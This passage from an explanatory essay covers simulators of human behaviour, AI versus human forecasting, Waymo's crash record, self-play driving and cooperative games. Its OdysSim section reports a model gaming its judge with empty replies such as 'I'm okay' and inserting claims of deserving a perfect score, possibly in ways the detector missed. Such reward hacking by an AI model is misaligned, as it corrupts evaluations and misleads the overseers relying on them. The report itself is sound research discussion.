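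Making simulated customers more difficult does not always help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports one test in which small assistants trained with customers who left out information did no better with such customers than those trained with ideal ones.

### OdysSim and "I'm okay"

Zhou, Sun and colleagues then tried to build a better simulator, OdysSim (*ODYSSIM*, 2026). They blame the unrealistic customers on training language models to be helpful and agreeable. They therefore started with a small model that hadn't had this training and trained it further on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including online discussions and conversations with chatbots. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for 23 tests of human-like behaviour, and trained the final model on the specialists' best replies.

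OdysSim averaged 64.6 on the 23 tests, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 65.5. When it played the customer in τ-bench, it scored 93.2 for its reactions to the assistant, almost the same as people's 93.5. But this score depends on how often certain words and changes of approach appear across the conversations, so a simulated customer could do well on it and still get annoyed at the wrong moments. OdysSim's overall index was 75.4, slightly below that of the best existing simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1.

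OdysSim was weakest on the part of the index that matters most for training. The assistant's success rate with OdysSim differed from its rate with people by about 25 points on average across levels of difficulty, compared with 12 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. Success rates from training with OdysSim would therefore be a misleading guide to which tasks a policy could already do, even though the simulated customers sounded more human.

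The reinforcement learning also led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one group of tests, the model had to reply as a particular person would, and a language model acting as judge took off points for each mistake it found. A reply that made five claims about what the person thinks and got two wrong would lose two points, while "I'm okay" would lose none. The model's replies shrank to phrases such as "I'm okay" and "I'm fine". In a test of social skills, it learned to claim in the dialogue that the relationship deserved a perfect score. A separate language model that Zhou and colleagues added to detect this kind of cheating found it in about 20% to 25% of cases.

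Zhou and colleagues fixed the short replies by rewarding replies that resembled the real person's in length and wording. They nearly eliminated the inserted remarks by penalising the model whenever the detector found one. The model might have learned to insert some remarks in ways the detector missed, but its replies became visibly more realistic.

Simulating people adds another layer of training, which can introduce its own errors. An assistant that practised on simulated customers who always answered "I'm okay" would learn that nothing it did upset anyone. Zhou and colleagues could correct the simulated replies because they had real ones to compare them with. Developers would have no real replies for an action that nobody has tried, so they would have to rely on the judge.

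### Will more data close the gap?

For now, simulated people are useful for estimating some group averages and for choosing which ideas to test. They are poor substitutes for particular individuals, and there is little evidence that they reliably predict how people will respond to untried actions.

Simulators will probably improve. Training on OdysSim's data raised the small model's average on the 23 tests from 26.9 to 41.1 even before reinforcement learning, and larger models trained on the same data predicted people's messages better. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in simulated people, such as too little variation and exaggerated experimental effects. Fine-tuning on other participants' interviews and answers typically removed about 69% of the distortion found in simulators given only demographics.

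Companies also have far more data than these researchers. Every A/B test measures how real people respond to a change, and a large website runs thousands of them. A model trained on enough of these results might learn to predict the outcomes of new tests, much as the weather model learned about cyclones in one ocean from those in others. The predictions would not have to be perfect, since Swift beat champion drone pilots after training in an imperfect simulator.

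Better language models haven't automatically been better simulators of people. On the customer-service index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the 74.7 of the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Zhou's team is right about the cause, different training should fix this. But some errors have persisted after different training. In the money games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model still predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, and that answer was now too generous instead of too selfish.

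More data also can't help if they leave out a relevant fact, such as a particular buyer's budget. A simulator can instead generate many possible buyers, but it has to estimate how likely each one is, whereas a poker program can calculate the odds of each hand in its practice games.

People are also hard to simulate because they adapt to the policies that simulators help to produce. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic models in 1976. Patterns in past behaviour reflect the policies of the time, so they may disappear when a government changes its policy to exploit them. If many companies trained sales assistants on the same simulated customers, real customers would learn to recognise the assistants' tactics, and the simulator would need to be updated.

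These objections are much weaker where a company can keep checking its simulator against real people. The streaming service can charge a few hundred customers £15, see how many leave, and correct the simulator before it sets a price for everyone. Someone negotiating a supply contract can't test an offer this way, because they get one answer from one buyer, and only after they have made the offer.

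## Predicting people: is human accuracy close to the limit?

A better simulator of buyers or voters would be of little use if experts already predict them about as well as possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people are already close to that limit in some important fields. They expect many real tasks to have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, but they attribute this to people's lack of speed and argue that few real tasks depend on speed in that way.

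They name forecasting as one such task and persuading people to act against their own interests as another. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold "particularly" for "teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

The argument holds only if chance accounts for much of the error and trained people have already removed most of the rest. There is good evidence that chance matters a great deal, but much less evidence that people are near the limit.

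### What makes an error irreducible

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who gives her a probability of q will on average score

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

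Even the perfect forecast, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and so does someone who overconfidently says 90%. On questions like this, no forecaster could outperform people by as wide a margin as AlphaZero outperforms chess players, because the perfect forecast scores only 0.04 better than a 50% guess.

But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the candidate's party has a private poll. Half the time such a poll is good news, and the candidate then wins 95% of the time. Otherwise she wins 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, so 70% is the best forecast for anyone who hasn't seen the poll. Someone who has seen it can say 95% or 45% as appropriate, and expects to score

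½ × (0.95 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.148.

So the poll lowers the limit from 0.21 to about 0.148. A forecaster who reads more sources has a lower limit than one who reads fewer, even for the same election.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, use a similar idea to divide a forecaster's avoidable error into an evidence gap and a reporting gap. With the Brier score, the sum is simple:

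expected score = limit with all the available evidence + loss from missing evidence + loss from misreading the evidence found.

For someone who hasn't seen the poll and says 90%, this is 0.1475 + 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.25, and only the first term can't be reduced.

Forecasting an election doesn't require fast reactions, but a fast reader can find more evidence before the deadline, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's point about speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's program reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster estimates a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He used to think AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but now thinks forecasters often rely on judgement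 because they have no time for proper analysis.

The condition about "simple automated tools" covers some of this advantage, since a person with a search engine and a translation program could also read the Ethiopian results. It's less clear whether a program that does a week's research in half an hour is a simple tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration, like giving a 90% probability to things that happen 70% of the time. A machine that won only by being better calibrated might not count against their claim.

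### Large errors and human limits

The Fragile Families Challenge is one of the best demonstrations that some outcomes are hard to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data from a long-running study of American children, with nearly 13,000 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

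Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen. Their measure, R², is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for predicting perfectly. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

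Machine learning added little here, but this doesn't show that the remaining error was due to chance. The teams had about three times as many variables as families, so they had few examples from which to learn subtle patterns. The data also stopped six years before the outcomes. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families and found that the data left out important parts of their lives. The challenge also didn't test whether people who knew the families could have made better predictions, so it can't show how close human accuracy is to the limit.

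Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared people with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They recruited participants online, without requiring any training in criminal justice, and gave them short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. On average they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 67% for the majority vote of a group and 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

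The conditions suited the human participants, so everyone's similar accuracy, about two in three, may not be a ceiling. Participants saw only a few facts about each defendant and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under those conditions, but statistical models did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants didn't get immediate feedback.

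In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand cases from New York City in which judges had to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The model predicted who would fail to return to court. They estimated that by detaining the defendants the model rated riskiest, the city could have cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people with no more failures to appear.

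The data had no outcomes for the people judges had jailed, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed much of it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, a useful comparison because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The figures are still estimates, because no court tried the policy.

The bail model wasn't much better at predicting than COMPAS. Given a random defendant who went on to fail or reoffend and another who didn't, each model gave the first a higher risk about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The comparison is rough because the cities and outcomes were different, but it suggests that much of the difference between the two studies comes from how well the humans did. Judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, for example. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a model trained to copy the judges'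 decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that some of the judges' errors varied from case to case and could cancel out.

So people can be far from the limit even where chance causes most of the error. How far depends partly on the feedback they get. A judge rarely gets a systematic record of how her decisions turned out, and never learns what a defendant she jailed would have done if released. Good forecasters write down probabilities, learn the results and track their accuracy, so forecasting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than bail does.

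### Learning from events that have already happened

Forecasting also suits machines because a forecast seldom changes the event, so a program can replay history, as it can with the baker's loaves and Amazon's orders. The program reads only what was available on some past date, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. That comparison provides an objective reward without a simulator of voters or generals.

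Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters in this way. They rewarded it with a *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports her honest probability. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

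The researchers supplied that model's information. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find its own, so that the reward could also improve how it searched. The study used more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Filters hid anything published after each question's cutoff date. After training, the model made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8 and was 30% to 40% better calibrated. It scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. A difference of 0.002 over 265 questions is too small to show which is more accurate, but the small model evidently performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5.

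AlphaBet gets more training from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates, as the evidence changes. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several forecasts for the same question, and each forecast's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues also show that this division can distort the probabilities the model learns when a question has several possible answers.

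A yes-or-no question shows how this could happen. Suppose the true chance is p and the model's forecasts are all close to q. Without the division, the average push on q is proportional to

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q,

so it stops when q equals p. With the division, each "yes" pushes q up as hard as each "no" pushes it down, and the average push becomes

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

For a 70% event, this is still positive at a forecast of 70%, so training keeps pushing the forecast towards 100%. A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts is not enough if a later training step changes what is rewarded.

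Chance also makes the training signal noisy. A correct 70% forecast still scores badly three times in ten. Telling a 70% chance from a 60% chance at two standard errors takes about 84 comparable events, and no two elections are alike, so a learner has to generalise across different kinds of question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tests whether models can learn despite this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than ignorance.

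Replaying history can also leak the answer. A model may have learned the result in training, or a web page with an old date may include a later correction. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting studies, does not accept several papers' claims to have beaten superforecasters. Contests about events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem.

### Parity on ForecastBench

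*Superforecasters* are the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as recounted by the Hindustan Times, found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit of accuracy, but this doesn't show whether superforecasters are too.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

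AI systems caught up slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values of about 0.15.

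Half of ForecastBench consists of "dataset" questions on subjects such as share prices and economic statistics, where a program can quickly look up long records. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

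The institute itself listed the main weakness, which is that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and so had to use statistics to compare people and machines that had answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the criticism is fair, especially as Narayanan and Kapoor specified teams. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved by that spring were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

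Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, tested whether 527 entries beat the prices they had been given. After correcting for the winners that so many tests would produce by luck, it found that none did and 442 did worse. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9.

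The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. Of all the entries, theirs and Cassi's system came closest to showing that they could improve on those prices. Other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so it's reasonable to test them separately, and when tested that way, both beat the market price. The human result comes from 39 people answering 57 market questions on one day in 2024. Their Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for market prices on the day the forecasts were due.

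That result bears on the question of limits because a market price combines the views of many people with money at stake. If the price were already as good as the public evidence allowed, nobody using that evidence could consistently improve on it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives further evidence that there is room for improvement. The AI system it describes was less accurate than the consensus of busy prediction markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone, so the system was using something the market had missed.

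A piece of algebra explains why this can work. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, the Brier score of their average forecast is always better than the average of their two scores by

(a − b)² / 4.

Two equally accurate forecasters who typically differ by 20 percentage points can therefore gain 0.01 by averaging their forecasts. If both had the same evidence and had reached the limit, they would give the same probabilities, so averaging would not help.

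### Pros against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives its best forecasters and AI systems the same new questions at the same time. Its Pro Forecasters are paid experts with strong records. In each tournament, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h),

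where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

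A score of −20 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. A score of −1.25 corresponds to giving it 69% instead of 57%. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI models would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That projection covered standard models with a fixed prompt, and specialised bots built from them do better.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring comparison, which covered 99 questions, so either team could be the better one. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the others, but Metaculus warns that there were too few of each type to draw conclusions.

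Individual people still had an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, though *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, perhaps because weaker bots shared errors that averaging couldn't remove.

This is the fairest test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it doesn't match their conditions exactly. The human "team" combines ten people's forecasts, whereas the teams in Good Judgment's experiments discussed the questions. The questions also range well beyond geopolitics (one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter), and all the spring ones resolved within about five months.

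### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, Metaculus's open forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

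Astral Codex Ten's July newsletter article, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reported that Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at only 15%, but the chance of one winning before 2030 at 95%.

A single Cup is weak evidence, though, because it has only about fifty questions. Metaculus's spring tournament had nearly twice as many for the Pros, yet the best person's average of 25.3 points still had a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 32. The two best bots' averages fell inside that range. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be good and lucky. Telling the Future compares such contests to exhibition matches, and the Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world.

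The scoring may also favour machines. The Cup gives the most points to entrants who are closest to the right answer for longest, so entrants gain by updating their forecasts as soon as there is news. A bot can check fifty questions every hour without stopping to sleep. Such frequent updating helps anyone who needs current forecasts, but it isn't the same as better judgement about a given set of evidence.

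Betting profits reflect the same mixture of skill, speed and luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That would be very hard to do by luck alone, but his program could look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, and he told Astral Codex Ten that it had already taken most of the easy profits. His results show that many prices were wrong, but not that the best human forecasters would have missed those mistakes.

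### If, because and in twenty years

Someone choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if she adopts it, and most tournament questions don't cover that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026. It reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on *conditional* questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. The staff thought the systems had improved since but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

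Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not help with a decision, because of the same kind of confounding that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records. For example, a bad economy might make a Democratic victory more likely and then continue after the election, without the victory being the cause. A forecaster can ask about many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins, which an AI system can do much more easily than a team of people. This approach still depends on including every circumstance that matters, and forecasters can only observe what happened after the actual election result.

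The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, as a simulator to score causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do in the real world. They hope that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and in the world, but nobody has shown that it is.

Long-range forecasts are also largely untested, because checking one can mean waiting twenty years. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still predict better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

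According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see this as one long run of bad luck, because advances in different AI abilities tend to happen at the same time. It may instead be a bias from relying on past rates of change while progress was speeding up. If so, the best human forecasters were well short of the limit on this topic, and the AI forecasters had the same weakness.

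### How the prediction stands

Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. No sound comparison shows AI systems meaningfully ahead of trained people, and the human team finished ahead in the summer tournament, though by only a quarter of a point. Nobody has run the test that the prediction describes, in which people answer geopolitical questions as a team with good tools.

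It has survived a much harder period than seemed likely in early 2025, when the Pros were winning easily. The bots have since closed nearly the whole gap without an accurate simulator of the people whose decisions they predict. We can't tell from parity whether they will stop there. The gap narrowed by only one point from spring to summer 2026, but it was already small, and a change of that size is well within chance.

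The claim that human accuracy is near the limit looks weaker than the prediction based on it. Judges deciding on bail were far from the limit. Superforecasters are better evidence for the claim, but they seem to have improved on market prices, and forecasts from an AI system that was less accurate than the market still contained information missing from market prices. There may not be room for a lead as large as AlphaZero's, especially on a close election, but a smaller lead could still be very valuable to a bank or a government. The prediction doesn't specify whether such a lead would count as "meaningful."

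In July Astral Codex Ten proposed waiting to see whether AI systems level off near the best people or keep improving, and expected a decisive answer within two years. Continued improvement would refute the prediction that human accuracy is close to the limit. Levelling off would be harder to interpret, because the bots might stop improving only because they are built from similar language models and read the same news. Averaging the best bots' forecasts with the best people's would help to show whether more accuracy is possible. If the average kept beating both, neither would have reached the limit.

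## Acting among people: driving, negotiation and persuasion

A driver or a negotiator affects what other people do next, so records of past behaviour can't fully replace a simulator. An election forecaster, by contrast, can learn from old elections because her forecasts don't change who wins. If the simulator argument is right, machines should stay near human level at tasks like driving and negotiation. Driving is the best test so far, because millions of people have shared the road with driverless cars.

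### Waymo's crash record

Driving was Lee's main example. Waymo reported in 2021 that its software had covered 20 billion miles in simulation, a thousand times as far as on real roads. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that the simulated distance was about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. He accepted that the cars crashed much less often than the average driver, but they didn't seem superhuman to him because they had trouble with unusual traffic patterns and directions from police officers, and didn't yet carry passengers on freeways. He thought simulation helped, but that the software could learn only a limited amount from it because simulated people sometimes behave differently from real ones.

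Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
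| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The human figure for injury crashes includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

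These are the company's own figures, but other evidence is consistent with them. The latest peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes.

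The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but the results varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also had to judge which minor incidents a human driver would have reported to the police. It counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, based on the rate of 4.06 per million miles given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute's judgements would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole difference.

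Outperforming the average driver is still an easy test, but insurance claims allow a slightly harder one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

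Finding the best drivers is even harder. Average drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on these streets, so nearly half of them would drive 200,000 miles without one. A clean record over many years therefore doesn't show that someone is exceptionally safe.

Waymo's software is now much better than the average driver at avoiding injury crashes on city streets in the five areas the company reports on. No one knows whether it is better than the best drivers. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

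Lee's other complaints have held up better. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 but paused these rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked some streets. That month the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. In these situations, a driver has to understand what other people are doing or what they expect of her.

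Waymo made up for its imperfect simulator partly with real data. Lee himself notes that the company used tens of millions of miles of recorded driving to check and improve its simulated traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, compare Waymo's development with AlphaZero's self-play. Better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which was then used to improve the cars further. This took over two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because each mistake could hurt someone.

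Driving systems can also learn partly from human driving. In 2023 Yiren Lu and colleagues, mostly at Waymo, trained a policy on over 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation alone worked well in ordinary traffic, but adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards reduced failures in the most dangerous situations by more than 38%.

Driving also makes limited demands on a simulator. The software mainly has to predict the next few seconds, and it can correct its prediction many times a second. Other drivers don't want a collision either. If the car can't work out what a police officer wants, it can usually stop, which is more likely to cause a traffic jam than an injury. In negotiation, by contrast, a company that misjudges a buyer's best alternative to a deal may not find out until it has lost the contract.

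### Learning to drive without human examples

Researchers at Apple tested whether a program could learn to drive without human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share a simplified city. One neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight processors.

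Each simulated road user earns reward for reaching its destination and loses it for collisions, running red lights, leaving its lane and sudden acceleration. The simulator weights these terms differently for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is controlling but not those of the vehicles around it, so it has to learn to cope with neighbours whose driving style it doesn't know. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had no accurate model of human drivers, so they used a wide range of invented ones instead.

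The resulting policy beat the best published results on three driving benchmarks, including those of programs designed specifically for one benchmark. One of the benchmarks, Waymax, uses scenes recorded from real traffic. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

In the Waymax test, the other cars followed routes that people had driven, but a simple rule-based program controlled their speed. The test therefore did not include the human drivers' reactions, so its description as driving among recorded human drivers is slightly misleading.

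The policy also drove 3 million km between incidents in simulation. American drivers cover about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable because all the other simulated road users were copies of the policy with settings that put safety first. Nobody tested the policy in a real car, which would have to work out the positions of nearby vehicles from its sensors. In simulation, the policy received those positions directly.

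Later attempts have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar method on a map of a real city and fell short of GIGAFLOW. The hand-written rewards were part of the problem, because the policies learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage in self-play over training one car among a mixture of simulated traffic.

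*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that training a policy for longer among copies of itself was not enough to teach it to handle traffic that behaved differently. It recommends varying the rewards, as GIGAFLOW does. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained policies on simulated camera images, and their skills transferred to tests with real-world images after a little adaptation.

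### Opponents and partners

AlphaZero became superhuman by playing only against itself, so it may seem odd that a driver needs such varied company. The difference is that Go has two players and one's gain is the other's loss. For games like this, which theorists call *zero-sum*, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over my strategies of (min over yours of my result) = min over your strategies of (max over mine of my result) = v.

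I have a strategy that gets me at least v on average whatever you do. If self-play finds that strategy, it works against every opponent, including people who play nothing like the copy I practised with. KataGo lost to a weak player because its training came close to such a strategy but didn't reach it.

When players have to cooperate, there is no such guarantee. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A program that practises with itself will settle on one side and score 1 every time. If it settles on the left, it will score 0 with American drivers. More practice with itself won't reveal the problem, because the simulator's physics and scoring are exact and only the simulated partner differs from real drivers. If there were ten equally good conventions, the program would have a one in ten chance of learning the one people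 use.

Keeping right is the best way to drive in America only because other people do it, so a program has to know this habit to drive well. Copying people doesn't limit its performance in this example.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and score points by serving it. In a cramped kitchen they have to avoid blocking each other. Carroll and colleagues trained one program by self-play and another with a partner that imitated recorded human players.

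The self-play program scored very well with its own copy, an excellent cook with unfamiliar habits, but much worse with people. The program that had practised with the imitation did better with people overall, even though the imitation was an inaccurate model of them. It sometimes got stuck, and the researchers had to add a rule to free it.

DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) then trained a program to cooperate with people without using human data. They first trained many self-play programs from different random starting points and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. The new program practised with all of these copies, so its partners varied in skill and habits. It cooperated with people better than a program trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it. As in GIGAFLOW, variety in training partly made up for not knowing how people behave.

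Negotiation poses a further difficulty because the two sides need a shared language. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain in English over how to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. When both programs learned by trial and error, their messages drifted from human language, since nothing in the reward required them to use it. The researchers solved this by letting only one program learn while the other, which imitated people, stayed fixed.

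### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines competition with cooperation. Seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. Von Neumann's guarantee no longer applies, because however well someone plays, the other six can combine against her.

Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA from scratch, through self-play, on a version of Diplomacy without messages. The same method produced superhuman play in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, DORA learned a style of play that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play.

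Their group at Meta went on to tie the program's search to a model of human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a, according to a model trained on recorded games, and let Q(a) be the value that search gives the move. The program looks for the policy π with the highest

expected Q − λ × KL(π ‖ τ),

where KL measures how far π has moved from human play and λ sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

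π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, and search estimates their values at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses A 46% of the time, B 51% and C 3%. With λ = 0.01, it chooses C 84% of the time. The smaller λ is, the more the program follows its search rather than human habits. It predicts the other players' moves in the same way, so its predictions favor sensible moves that people actually make.

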